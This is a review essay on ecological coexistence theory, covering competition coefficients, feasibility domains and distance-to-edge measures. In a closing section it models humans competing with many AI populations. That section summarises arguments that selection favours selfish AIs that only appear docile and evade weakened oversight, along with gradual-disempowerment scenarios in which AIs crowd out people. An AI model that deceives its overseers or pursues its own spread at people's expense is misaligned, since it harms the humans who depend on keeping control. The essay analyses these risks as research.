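In *Disentangling the effects of external perturbations on coexistence and priority effects*, Song, Rohr and colleagues (2020) argue that ecologists need both frameworks, because environmental change can alter growth rates, competition or both. The relative competition coefficients Chesson uses combine the two, since each is an absolute coefficient divided by a growth rate.

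This merging has caused confusion about the rule that competitors coexist if each limits itself more than it limits the other. The rule holds for relative coefficients but can fail for absolute ones. Suppose both species limit themselves with an absolute strength of 1, species 1 harms species 2 with strength 1.5, and species 2 harms species 1 with strength 0.4. If r1 is 1 and r2 is 2, both persist, at abundances of 0.5 and 1.25. Species 1 reduces species 2's growth more than its own, but species 2 persists because its intrinsic growth rate is twice as high.

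Less rain can move a pair's growth rates relative to a fixed cone by changing seed production without competitors, or it can move the cone's edges by changing competition. Van Dyke and colleagues' disputed claim that competition changed more in the rainfall experiment would mean that less rain mostly moved the edges.

Song and colleagues extend the cone to priority effects, where the formula for its width is the same but the two edges swap places. Lower niche overlap widens the range of growth rates that allow coexistence and narrows the range that produces a priority effect. They report that overlap matters more for coexistence than for priority effects, but this is partly due to the scale on which overlap is measured. Coexistence occurs at overlaps from 0 to 1, while priority effects occur at any overlap above 1. If competition is balanced, overlaps of 0.5 and 2 give cones of the same width.

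Their main theoretical result is a trade-off between the width of the cone and tolerance of changes in competition. For a given niche overlap, the cone is widest when competition is balanced, which makes the fitness ratio equal to r1/r2, but tolerance of changes in competition is greatest when the fitness ratio is 1. A pair of species can maximize both only if their growth rates are equal.

However, a wide cone doesn't necessarily leave room for the growth rates to change. Suppose r1 is 1, r2 is 1.5 and the overlap is 0.5. With balanced competition, the cone is 37° wide and r2/r1 must stay between 0.5 and 2, so raising r2 by one-third eliminates species 1. If competition instead offsets the difference in growth rates, the cone narrows slightly to 35°, but r2/r1 can range between 0.75 and 3, so r2 could almost double or halve without eliminating either species. Song and colleagues acknowledge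 that the starting position determines how much change a pair can tolerate. In this example it reverses the trade-off, because the pair that better tolerates changes in competition also has more room for changes in growth.

They then looked for the trade-off in pairs of the same 18 annual plants. In most pairs, whether they coexisted or had a priority effect, the fitness ratio was close to the ratio of growth rates, and Song and colleagues concluded that these communities maximise tolerance of changes in growth rates. A simpler explanation is that the fitness ratio is the ratio of growth rates multiplied by a factor for competition, and the growth rates of these plants differ by factors of up to thousands. The two ratios would therefore be similar regardless of how much change the communities tolerated, unless competition were almost as uneven in the opposite direction. Song and colleagues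 also caution that some of the pairs had never been seen growing together in the field.

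## Larger communities: how close a community is to losing a species

Because the cone isn't round, neither its size nor the angle between a community's growth rates and the cone's centre shows how easily the community would lose a species. Ecologists ran into this problem on a larger scale while debating networks of plants and pollinators.

### The dispute about plant–pollinator networks

Many plant–pollinator networks are nested, meaning that the partners of specialists are a subset of the partners of generalists. In 2009 Ugo Bastolla and colleagues concluded that nestedness reduces competition and lets more species coexist. Other studies found that nested communities recover less well from small disturbances, or that nestedness matters little after accounting for how many partners each species has.

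In *On the structural stability of mutualistic systems* (2014), Rudolf Rohr, Serguei Saavedra and Jordi Bascompte argued that these results conflicted because each study had simulated its networks with particular parameter values. Growth rates that let every species persist in one network can fall outside the feasibility domain of another, so the same network can look robust or fragile depending on the growth rates chosen. They instead held interactions fixed, calculated the growth rates at the centre of the domain, and changed those rates at random to measure how far they could move before the network lost a species.

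They found that the tolerated range was wider in nested networks, and that it widened further as mutualism grew stronger, up to the point where the community would become unstable. Networks observed in nature came close to maximizing this range.

The same measure can show how much a single partnership contributes. *Estimating the risk of species interaction loss in mutualistic communities* compared the feasibility of networks with and without each of 3,399 plant-animal links. It excluded another 931 links because removing them would have left a species with no partners, and these were slightly more vulnerable than the rest.

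### How the domain changes with the number of species

Grilli, Adorisio and colleagues (2017), in *Feasibility and coexistence of large ecological communities*, extended the method to food webs and to random communities with any mixture of interactions. They found that the size of the domain in a large random community depends only on the number of species and on the mean, variance and correlation of interaction strengths. Two communities that match on these have domains of the same size, even if one consists of predators and prey and the other of competitors and mutualists.

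The mean interaction strength has the largest effect on the size of the domain. As species are added, the domain shrinks if they harm each other on average and grows if they help each other. But mutualists can't help each other too much, or their populations would grow without limit. If each of ten species limits itself with strength 1 and helps all the others, Grilli and colleagues' stability condition requires the average help to be below 0.1. For 100 species, the limit is 0.01.

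Competitors that all affect each other equally show how quickly the domain shrinks. Suppose every species limits itself with strength 1 and each of the others with strength a. Under Svirezhev and Logofet's rule from the last section, which scales growth rates to add up to 1, the share of growth rates that lets all S species persist is

( (1 − a) / (1 + (S − 1)·a) )^(S − 1).

| Number of species | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
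|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0000000004 | 0.0012 |

These shares exaggerate the danger to large communities. If every species has a growth rate of 1, any one species can lose up to half of its growth rate before it disappears, both in the pair with a = 0.5 and in the ten-species community with a = 0.1. Yet the share is 0.33 for the pair and 0.0012 for the ten species. The share falls because more species means more conditions to meet at once, even when each condition is no stricter. Domain sizes should therefore be compared only between communities with the same number of species.

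Grilli and colleagues then examined 89 mutualistic networks (59 of pollinators and 30 of animals that disperse seeds) and 15 food webs. Their formula for random communities predicted the size of the mutualistic networks' domains very well (R² = 0.98), but overestimated the size of the food webs' domains. The structure of real mutualistic networks widened the domain when all interactions were equally strong, which supports Rohr's group. This effect weakened when interaction strengths varied, and it was negligible compared with the effect of mean interaction strength.

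These networks are only partly empirical, because the data record which species interact but not how strongly. Grilli and colleagues drew the strengths from probability distributions, using more than 1,000 settings for the mutualistic networks and more than 350 for the food webs. The results therefore show how the pattern of links affects the domain across a range of assumed strengths, but not how large any particular community's domain is.

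### Why the shape of the domain matters

For three species, the domain is a triangle on a sphere. Each corner represents one species' arrow, so each side joins two species. Grilli and colleagues show that a side is short when its two species interact in similar ways with the whole community.

The trio from the last section, where every species limits the others with strength 0.5, has three equal sides. We can build another trio with a domain of the same size by letting species 1 and 2 compete more strongly with each other and less with species 3:

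| | Even trio | Uneven trio |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between species 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Competition between species 3 and each of the others | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Size of the domain, Ω | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sides of the domain | 34°, 34°, 34° | 13°, 71°, 71° |

Suppose the species in the uneven trio have growth rates of 1, 1 and 0.4, which give abundances of 0.54, 0.54 and 0.24. If a change in climate raises the growth rates of species 1 and 2 equally, species 3 persists until both rates reach 2.4. But if the change lowers the rate of species 1 by 0.12 and raises that of species 2 by 0.09, species 1 disappears. Because species 1 and 2 are similar, a disturbance that favours one over the other is more dangerous than one that favours both.

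Grilli and colleagues found that the domains of the mutualistic networks they analysed were about the same size as those of random communities, but their sides varied much more in length. The mutualistic communities may therefore withstand large changes in most directions but lose species after small changes in a few. Grilli and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the dispute about nestedness, since a network could look robust or fragile in a simulation depending on the direction of the disturbance.

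### Measuring the distance to the edge

Ω measures how likely species are to coexist when their growth rates are unknown. A conservationist usually has a community whose species already coexist and wants to know how much change it can take. *The distribution of distances to the edge of species coexistence* (Desallais, Loreau and Arnoldi, 2025) measures the smallest change in growth rates that would remove at least one species.

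The calculation uses the inverse of the matrix of competition coefficients, which converts growth rates into abundances. Let wi be the length of the inverse matrix's row for species i (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A change of a given size in the growth rates can lower the abundance of species i by at most wi times that size, so the smallest change that removes species i is Ni/wi. The community's distance to the edge is

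d = (√S / |r|) × the smallest value of Ni/wi,

where |r| is the length of the vector of growth rates. The factor in front makes the result relative to how fast the species typically grow. A distance of 0.1 means that changing one species' growth rate by less than 10% of the typical rate can't remove any species, and neither can a change of the same overall size spread over several species.

For the even trio, wi is 1.66 for every species:

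| Growth rates | Abundances | Angle from the centre, θ | Distance to the edge, d | Lost first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0° | 0.30 | any |
| 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 14.4° | 0.08 | species 2 or 3 |
| 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.05 | 8.9° | 0.03 | species 3 |

The community in the last row is closer to both the centre and the edge than the one above it. The uneven trio is more fragile than the even one by this measure, although their domains are the same size. The uneven trio's most robust state is 0.18 from the edge, compared with 0.30 for the even trio's.

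Desallais and colleagues also calculate whether a given distance is large or small for a community with those interactions. In a flat triangle, the share of coexistence states within a distance z of the edge is 1 − (1 − z/D*)², where D* is the greatest distance possible. This is a good approximation for the even trio. About 46% of the combinations of growth rates that allow coexistence are closer to the edge than 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so that community is about as robust as one would expect. For growth rates of 1, 1 and 0.7, the figure is about 21%.

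For S species, Desallais and colleagues replace the exponent 2 with one that is usually close to 0.8·S. Most states of a large community are therefore close to the edge, where a species is lost. Even if species don't affect each other, a disturbance of 0.1 could remove a species from about 22% of states with three species, 57% with ten and over 98% with fifty. This is because, if growth rates are random, a large community probably contains at least one species whose growth rate is already near zero. The distance to the edge thus indicates how hard it is to avoid losing even one species, which is a very demanding standard for a community of fifty.

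### Which species disappears first

The species with the smallest Ni/wi is the first to go extinct, and it is not always the rarest. In the uneven trio with growth rates of 1, 1 and 0.4, species 3 is less than half as abundant as the others, but its scaled distance from extinction is 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the other two. Species 1 and 2 are more sensitive because each declines when the other increases.

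Models of communities spread over many patches give a similar result. *A novel metric for species vulnerability and coexistence in spatially-extended ecosystems* (2025) combines each species' parameters into a single number, its competitive balance, and finds that a species' vulnerability depends on dispersal as well as abundance. *Dispersal diversity buffers species vulnerability to local extinction* measures vulnerability as how far a community is from the threshold at which a given species can no longer survive competition.

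*Structural asymmetry in biotic interactions* (Allen-Perkins, García-Callejas and colleagues, 2023) gives a related measure that uses only the interactions, not the observed growth rates. Joining the most robust point of the domain to its corners divides the domain into one piece per species. Species i's piece contains the growth rates for which that species is closest to being lost. In the even trio, each piece is a third of the domain. In the uneven trio, species 1 and 2 have about 46% each and species 3 has about 7%. An index of evenness among the pieces is 1 for the even trio and 0.82 for the uneven one.

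Allen-Perkins and colleagues compared these vulnerabilities with records of grassland plants. Desallais and colleagues report that the rankings were consistent with how the plants' populations changed over time. This is the best evidence so far that the shape of the domain matters outside models, although agreement in rankings doesn't show that the measure can predict how large a disturbance a species will survive.

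Desallais and colleagues applied their measure to eight grassland species from long-term experiments at Wageningen in the Netherlands. Other researchers had already estimated the competition coefficients by growing the species alone and in pairs. Of the 70 possible sets of four species, 27 were feasible. Some of these were about as robust as their interactions allowed, and others were much closer to losing a species than most states with the same interactions.

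They also compared how much competition each species received with how vulnerable it was. Species that received more competition were usually more vulnerable, but not always. A species that receives little competition can still be vulnerable if it harms the others so much that they can persist only while it is rare. A species that receives strong competition can be safe if the others need it to be abundant. *Rumex acetosa*, a common weed, was usually both safe and little affected by competition. Most species kept similar roles across the sets of four, perhaps because the roles depend on traits that don't change with the neighbours.

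### What the reviewers objected to

Oscar Godoy, one of Allen-Perkins's co-authors, reviewed this work for Peer Community in Ecology, which publishes its reviews of preprints. He objected that his 2023 paper with Allen-Perkins had already examined how small a disturbance could remove a species. Desallais and colleagues agreed that their first version had overstated its novelty, and now present the formula for the distribution of distances and the classification of species' roles as their contributions.

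An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a feasible equilibrium may be unstable, so the revised version considers only D-stable matrices. Another reviewer, Pablo Lechón, wanted a test of whether the distances predict extinctions. Desallais and colleagues added simulations in which the measures predicted how long species coexisted in a changing environment. They concede that this proves little, because the simulated communities follow the same Lotka–Volterra model as the theory.

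In his recommendation, *How environmental perturbations affect coexistence*, De Laender (2024) regards the link between interactions and the shape of the domain as the main advance. He also notes that ecologists can use the method only where they can estimate the interactions. That is a serious limit for communities of more than about ten species, which simple pairwise methods handle worst.

### Are all growth rates equally likely?

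Ω treats every direction of growth rates as equally likely, but in real environments some are more likely than others. The usual reply is that Ω is meant to compare sets of interactions under a neutral assumption, not to predict environmental conditions. Ecologists can also exclude impossible growth rates. For example, *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence* counts only positive growth rates because no species in the experiment could have a negative one.

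The distance from the observed growth rates to the edge doesn't depend on the assumption, which is a good reason to prefer this measure. Judging whether that distance is unusually large does depend on it, however, because that requires comparing the community with all its other possible states. The distance also treats all directions of change as equally relevant. In the uneven trio, a drought that harms species 1 and 2 equally is much less dangerous than the distance of 0.18 suggests. With data on how the growth rates had varied over the past 20 years, one could get a more useful answer by measuring the distance in the directions that droughts and warm years push them.

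### What if the environment also changes the interactions?

The domain is defined only for a fixed set of interactions. Desallais and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a change in the environment does not alter these interactions, and the dispute about the Californian rainfall experiment was partly about this assumption.

In the even trio with growth rates of 1, 0.6 and 0.6, reducing the growth rate of species 2 by 11% removes it. Raising every competition coefficient between species from 0.5 to 0.6 removes both species 2 and species 3. If the three growth rates were equal, all three species would coexist at any competition strength below 1.

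Marcus, Turner and Bunin (2024), in *Extinctions as a vestige of instability*, map the region of coexistence in terms of interaction strengths instead of growth rates, for any number of species that compete symmetrically. *Time-varying ecological interactions characterise equilibrium and stability* (2025) lets the interactions vary with the environment and recalculates the equilibrium, the size of the domain and the asymmetry of its shape at each environmental value. This requires estimates of every interaction in several environments. Interactions were already hard to estimate in the rainfall experiment, which had only two environments and six species.

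### Models other than Lotka–Volterra

Grilli and colleagues discuss conditions under which their results would carry over to nonlinear models, but their main results assume linear effects.

*Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) adds higher-order interactions, in which the presence of one species changes the effect that two others have on each other. It shows that these interactions can restore stable coexistence where pairwise interactions alone don't allow it, and links the result to game theory, where similar equations describe how strategies spread. But in a ten-species model, including every product of two abundances would add 550 coefficients to estimate to the 100 pairwise ones.

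Because the method looks only at equilibria, it may also not cover communities that persist while their species' abundances cycle, as those of rock–paper–scissors competitors can. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* points out that mathematicians use "structural stability" when studying any change in a system's behaviour, such as a shift from a steady state to cycles. Ecologists have mostly used it for the loss of a feasible steady state.

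### Fluctuating environments

The structural approach has explained little about how fluctuations help species coexist. *Coexistence and extinction in stochastic Lotka–Volterra systems with Volterra–Lyapunov stable interactions* (October 2026) partly fills this gap. It adds random noise to the growth rates and shows that, if the interactions meet the Volterra-dissipative condition from the last section, the species coexist exactly when a corresponding model without noise has a feasible equilibrium. Checking this only requires solving a set of linear equations and confirming that the solutions are positive.

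The noise lowers each species' long-run growth rate by half the variance of the noise, which can help its competitors. Without noise, the even trio with growth rates of 1, 1 and 0.6 loses species 3. If species 1 experiences noise with a variance of 0.6, its long-run rate falls from 1 to 0.7, and all three species persist with average abundances of 0.25, 0.85 and 0.05. The 2026 work has a similar example, in which noise on one species increases the number that survive.

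This extends the structural approach to noisy environments, but it omits the mechanisms that interested Chesson. In this model, competition has a linear effect on growth, so species can't differ in how they respond to its fluctuations, which rules out relative nonlinearity. The noise also doesn't depend on how much competition a species faces, which rules out the storage effect. Noise can change which species has the advantage, but it can't give an advantage to whichever species is rare. Studying communities that persist because different species do well in different years still requires methods based on invasion growth rates.

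### Species that help each other

Both approaches began with competitors, and some ecologists think this has distorted the whole field. In *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) argue that ecologists start by expecting competitive exclusion and then treat diversity as a paradox to be explained. They trace this expectation to assumptions about scarce resources, a Malthusian struggle for existence and winner-takes-all contests.

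Adler and colleagues reply to them and to a 2025 paper by James and colleagues, which they read as making a similar complaint. Both papers criticize studies that fitted models in which species could only harm each other. One was Chu and Adler's analysis of grasslands, so Adler is partly defending his own work. Adler and colleagues reply that the limitation was in those models, not in the theory. The invasion test works with positive interactions as long as the resident populations don't grow without limit, and invasion graphs handle cases where some species can't live without others.

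Suppose two species limit themselves with strength 1 and help each other with strength 0.2. Species 1 has a growth rate of 1 and species 2 has a growth rate of −0.1, so species 2 would die out alone. Species 1 settles at an abundance of 1 on its own, and species 2 can then invade at a rate of −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. The two persist at abundances of about 1.02 and 0.10. The invasion graph leads from the empty community to species 1 and then to the pair. The structural approach gives the same answer, because mutual help widens the cone of growth rates that allow coexistence to about 113°, enough to include some negative rates. Ω is about 1.25, so it can no longer be read as the probability that randomly chosen positive growth rates allow coexistence.

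The condition about unlimited growth excludes strong mutualism from Lotka–Volterra models, where two species that help each other more than they limit themselves grow without bound. Strong mutualism requires a different model because real benefits level off. For example, a plant gains little from more visits once its flowers are pollinated. Chesson's formula for niche overlap also fails when only one species benefits, so ecologists need another definition for that case, such as Spaak and De Laender's.

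Adler and colleagues therefore answer well the claim that the theory must change before it can include positive interactions. They answer less well the complaint that researchers habitually fit models that exclude these interactions. Such models can't reveal facilitation even if the theory allows for it, and *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress* found widespread weak facilitation when it allowed for positive interactions.

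The structural approach has been easier to apply to mutualists, partly because Rohr's group designed it for them. In *Experimental evidence of the importance of multitrophic structure for species persistence*, Bartomeus, Saavedra and colleagues (2021) used an experimental community of plants and pollinators to ask whether competition within each group must be studied together with the interactions between the groups. They concluded that this wider structure affects which species persist. *Cooperation maximizes biodiversity*, by Godoy et al., applied the approach to cooperation more generally. In their framework, cooperation lets species persist that the environment would otherwise exclude, and the presence of some species allows others to persist.

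Such dependence also makes a community's history matter more. Godoy et al. find that cooperation promotes multistability, so the same species in the same environment can settle into different communities. A species that relies on a partner might be well inside the domain and still fail to return after a disaster if its partner has also disappeared.

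## Humans among many AI competitors: the formulations compared

AI systems currently need people to make their chips, supply their electricity and repair their data centres. While that lasts, AIs gain from keeping humans around, as a plant gains from its pollinators. The worrying case is that AIs stop needing people but still compete with them for energy, land and income. Humans would then face many competitors at once, which is when pairwise results are least reliable.

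*Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) mentions uses of ecologists' Lotka–Volterra models in technology substitution and business competition. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes humans and survival-driven AIs as two species competing for finite resources, but it does not put this competition into equations.

### Why AIs might crowd people out

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between AIs will favour the ones that care least about people. Natural selection needs only the three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs are likely to meet all three, because firms adapt them to different tasks, developers build new models from old ones, and customers adopt whichever work best.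 Hendrycks expects many AIs rather than a single dominant one, partly because a group of specialists outperforms a group of generalists.

Hendrycks also argues that selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better. Some developers may build AIs that put people first, but he expects others to build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

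Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders select for traits such as docility and obedience. Boudry also warns, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that undirected selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures in silicon as readily as in carbon.

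The dispute is therefore about who selects the AIs. The comparison with domestication is convincing as long as people choose which AIs to copy and can tell docile AIs from those that only seem docile. Hendrycks doubts both conditions, because he expects firms to drop oversight to save money and points out that an AI can spread by appearing useful to its user.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, raise a similar concern without assuming that AIs become selfish. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AIs do most of the work, people lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen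 to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, of which only the second resembles what ecologists call exclusion. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects fear of AI to provoke political movements and conflict, which could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think firms profiting from AI will use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not good reasons to think that resistance would succeed.

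Economists reply more generally that people can still earn a living by trading with AIs that are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of software or 100 of care, and a person can produce 1 of software or 10 of care. The AI gives up one unit of software for each unit of care, while the person gives up only a tenth. By the principle of comparative advantage, both can gain from trade if the person provides care and the AI writes software.

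The argument's weakness is that it shows people gain from trade, but not that they earn a living wage. If people can keep adding AIs until an hour of AI time costs only what it takes to run, say $2, then the 100 units of care an AI provides in that hour cost $2, and nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents for 10 units. The person earns more only while AI time is scarce enough to be expensive.

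*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models this limit. Wages stay high until automation passes a threshold, then fall to what the equivalent capital would earn, even though some tasks still need people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls human comparative advantage "precarious" and expects it to be limited to a shrinking set of areas, such as checking the work of AI agents and deciding what they should aim for. People could still live on capital or government payments, so low wages alone wouldn't exclude them. The trade argument also shows that an AI can help people while competing with them, so a model needs to account for the net effect.

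### Two models of humans and AIs together

Two papers from 2026 model humans and AIs together, but neither uses competition coefficients or invasion growth rates. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AIs that help people. In their model, each copy of an AI either spends all its resources on replicating or diverts a fraction c of them to helping humans. With probability p in each AI generation, a failure hits every copy in a lineage at once. Humans can restore copies afterwards, and if they prefer to restore the helpful ones, helping works like insurance against these failures.

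When humans offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Here s is the probability that humans restore a helpful copy, and 1 − s is the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. hA and hH are the abilities of the AIs and of humans to restore copies. With p = 0.1, c = 0.2, perfect targeting and no self-repair, half of the behaviour is helpful. If s falls to 0.8, the share falls to 0.2.

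The human population grows at the rate

γ + Λ · (f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋),

where γ is the growth rate without AI, β₊ and β₋ are the benefit and harm that AI activity causes, and Λ increases with the number of AIs per person. When AIs can outgrow humans without their help, humans survive in the long run only if f exceeds a threshold. Selection can favour some help and still leave f too low.

When there are fewer people, they can restore fewer AIs, so AIs gain less by helping and the human population shrinks further. Lo and Zhao simulated this for AIs that can partly repair themselves, with a threshold of 0.32. With these settings, the formula above puts humans on the safe side once their capacity to restore AIs is almost six times the AIs' own. Humans reached that level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, which differed only in when the failures happened. In this model, AIs that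 can't repair themselves never drive humans to extinction, because a shrinking human population leaves the AIs exposed to the next failure.

In Lo and Zhao's two-population model, neither population has an upper limit, so coexistence means that both grow forever. The harm to humans is an assumed number instead of a result of sharing resources. For these reasons, it isn't a competition model in the ecological sense. The model also assumes that AI behaviour adjusts to selection immediately, although Lo and Zhao find that adjustment could take 12 to 45 human generations in their examples. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

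Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts from mutual benefit. The simulation follows human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points on a grid, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7% to a state with little benefit for anyone. Removing governance reduced the coexistence index from 0.99 to 0.32, and excessive governance reduced it to 0.35. However, the index counts a high level of AI development as part of coexistence, so strict governance scores badly partly by definition.

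Chakraborty also proves that, under a condition on the interactions, the system always settles at one equilibrium. He calls it a coexistence equilibrium, but his definition doesn't require human wellbeing to be positive there. Ensuring that takes further assumptions, since stability again doesn't guarantee feasibility. The condition can't hold in his simulations, because they end in several different states.

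Neither model can show how well Chesson's test or its rivals would handle many AIs. Assessing that requires a model with competition coefficients, and for now any such model is only an illustration borrowed from ecology.

### What the ecological terms would mean

Abundance is easy to define for people but harder to define for AIs, because one company may run a million copies of one model. Lo and Zhao count the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model as one individual, so a larger model counts as several. An AI's growth rate is the rate at which income from existing copies pays for new ones. The human growth rate is births minus deaths, which depend on food, housing and income.

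Whether humans coexist with AI competitors can depend on the unit of abundance. Relative disempowerment counts as coexistence if abundance means the number of people, since everyone is alive, but it is close to exclusion if abundance means people's share of income or decisions. The mathematics works with either unit, so we can't use ecology to decide which one matters.

The competition coefficients summarise effects on shared resources. An AI harms people by raising energy or land prices and lowering wages, and it helps them by making goods such as medicine cheaper. Its coefficient is the net harm. Defenders of the comparative-advantage reply in effect claim that this coefficient is small or negative. AIs limit each other by competing for chips, power and customers, and humans limit AIs by using resources that AIs could otherwise use.

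Two AIs count as separate populations only to the extent that they depend on different resources or customers. Two copies of a model that run on the same chips and serve the same customers limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves, so they belong to one population. The number of companies or models is therefore a poor guide to the number of competitors.

### A toy model with many AIs

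Suppose that humans and every AI population have an intrinsic growth rate of 1 and limit themselves with strength 1. Humans and each AI limit each other with strength 0.4, and AIs limit each other with strength 0.3. These strengths are absolute competition coefficients. Nobody has estimated any of these numbers, and they serve only to compare the methods.

Without humans, n AI populations settle at an abundance of 1/(0.7 + 0.3n) each. A small human population then grows at

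1 − 0.4n/(0.7 + 0.3n).

| AI populations | Total AI abundance without humans | Human growth rate when rare | Human abundance alongside the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.70 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.26 | −0.30 | 0 |

Humans coexist with any one of these AIs, but not with seven or more. Total AI abundance rises more and more slowly as more AIs are added and never exceeds 1/0.3, or 3.33, so the AIs cannot reduce human growth by more than 0.4 × 3.33 = 1.33. Humans with an intrinsic growth rate above 1.33 would therefore persist among any number of AIs.

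More generally, let e be the effect of each AI on humans and b the effect of each AI on another. If all growth rates are equal and e is no greater than b, adding AIs slows human growth but never makes it negative. If e is greater than b, meaning that AIs crowd humans more than they crowd each other, humans disappear when the number of AIs reaches (1 − b)/(e − b), which is seven here. When growth rates differ, adding AIs can exclude humans only if e/b exceeds the ratio of human to AI growth rates.

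Competition between AIs therefore protects humans. If the AIs were interchangeable (b = 1), their total abundance would stay at 1 however many there were, and humans would always grow at 0.6 when rare. If the AIs became more specialised, as Hendrycks expects, and b fell to 0.1, three would be enough to exclude humans.

In MacArthur's model, such coefficients can arise when all populations share one resource, such as electricity, and each also has a resource to itself. If humans consume the shared resource at a rate of 0.73 and each AI at 0.55, multiplying the rates gives 0.4 between humans and AIs and 0.3 between AIs. AIs crowd humans more than they crowd each other because humans rely more heavily on the shared resource. If humans consumed it at a rate of 0.5 and nothing else changed, e would be 0.27 and no number of AIs could exclude them.

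Hendrycks emphasises that AIs can copy themselves without limit, while people need about 20 years to raise an adult. But multiplying an AI's whole growth equation by 1,000, including the terms for competition, only makes the AI reach equilibrium sooner and doesn't change any equilibrium in the model. Faster copying harms humans if it lets AIs keep growing at resource levels where they would otherwise stop.

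The model also gives some support to Hendrycks's claim that helpful AIs lose out. Suppose seven AIs have settled without humans and an eighth, otherwise the same, gives up part of its growth rate to help people. It can still establish itself if it gives up less than 25%, because it partly depends on resources that the others don't use. Among 100 AIs, it can give up only about 2%.

### What each formulation finds in the model

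Humans and any one AI have a niche overlap of 0.4, so they can coexist if their fitness ratio is between 0.4 and 2.5. Their ratio is 1, well inside that range. Any two AIs also coexist. Every pair in a community of humans and 100 AIs would therefore pass the two-species test, yet humans would die out in the full community.

The test addresses the sensible question of whether people could live alongside one particular AI. That could be the right question if a single system came to dominate, or if all AIs were similar enough to count as one population. But the test gives false reassurance when there are many different AIs.

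The invasion test, applied to the whole community, gives the right answer for every row of the table. Humans pass with six or fewer AIs and fail with more. The result doesn't depend on the starting abundances, because these coefficients meet the Volterra-dissipative condition.

By Spaak and De Laender's definitions, humans' niche difference stays at 0.6 as the number of AIs grows. Their fitness difference falls from 0 with one AI to −1.5 with seven, at which point humans can no longer invade.

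The invasion test is a good way to ask whether humanity would recover from a disaster that left few survivors. It's less suitable for asking whether today's eight billion people would persist, since they aren't rare. A small group of survivors couldn't run a power grid or a hospital system, so humans probably have an Allee effect and might fail the test even if a large population would be safe.

In Lo and Zhao's simulations, a few people among many self-repairing AIs could restore almost none of the AIs, so the AIs would gain nothing by helping and the people would decline. Humans would therefore fail the invasion test in every run, although in about half of the runs they started out numerous enough to keep growing.

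The test also covers only the AIs that already exist. Humans could pass against five AIs and fail after companies launched two more.

**Persistence time.** The invasion test gives the same result for eight AIs as for 100, but the human population would decline at very different speeds. Suppose a growth rate of 1 in the model corresponds to 2% a year. A small human population would then take about 1,070 years to halve with eight AIs and about 114 years with 100. Policymakers would treat these as different problems, and the coefficients would hardly stay fixed for a thousand years.

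Persistence time also shows how fragile some of the successes are. Noise lowers long-run growth by half its variance, so with five AIs, a variance of 0.18 in human growth would cancel the 0.09 margin if the AIs' growth didn't vary. The invasion test could include this variation, but only persistence time indicates how long people would persist if the margin were negative.

The drawback is that persistence times are hard to predict, even when the model is known. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022), simulations with identical settings gave anything from exclusion within one season to coexistence for more than a million generations. Those populations were small, and chance births and deaths matter much less for billions of people. But shocks that affect everyone at once don't average out, however large the population. In Lo and Zhao's runs, the timing of such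 shocks alone determined whether humans were safe.

**The structural approach.** With the interactions unchanged and the AIs' growth rates fixed at 1, humans need a growth rate above 0.40 to persist with one AI, 0.91 with five and 1.08 with ten. The invasion calculation gives the same limits, but the structural approach expresses them as a margin of safety. With five AIs, humans would disappear if their growth rate fell by about 9%, or if all the AIs' growth rates rose by 10%. These margins are useful because people and governments can affect growth rates, for example through income support or a tax on computing.

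The usual measure of the size of the feasibility domain is much less useful here. Under Svirezhev and Logofet's rule, the share of growth rates that allow humans and every AI to persist falls from 0.43 with one AI to 0.0009 with five. Most of this fall occurs because the measure requires all five AIs to survive, which isn't the concern of someone worried about human extinction. The distance to the edge of the domain has the same fault unless it is measured only to the part where humans are lost.

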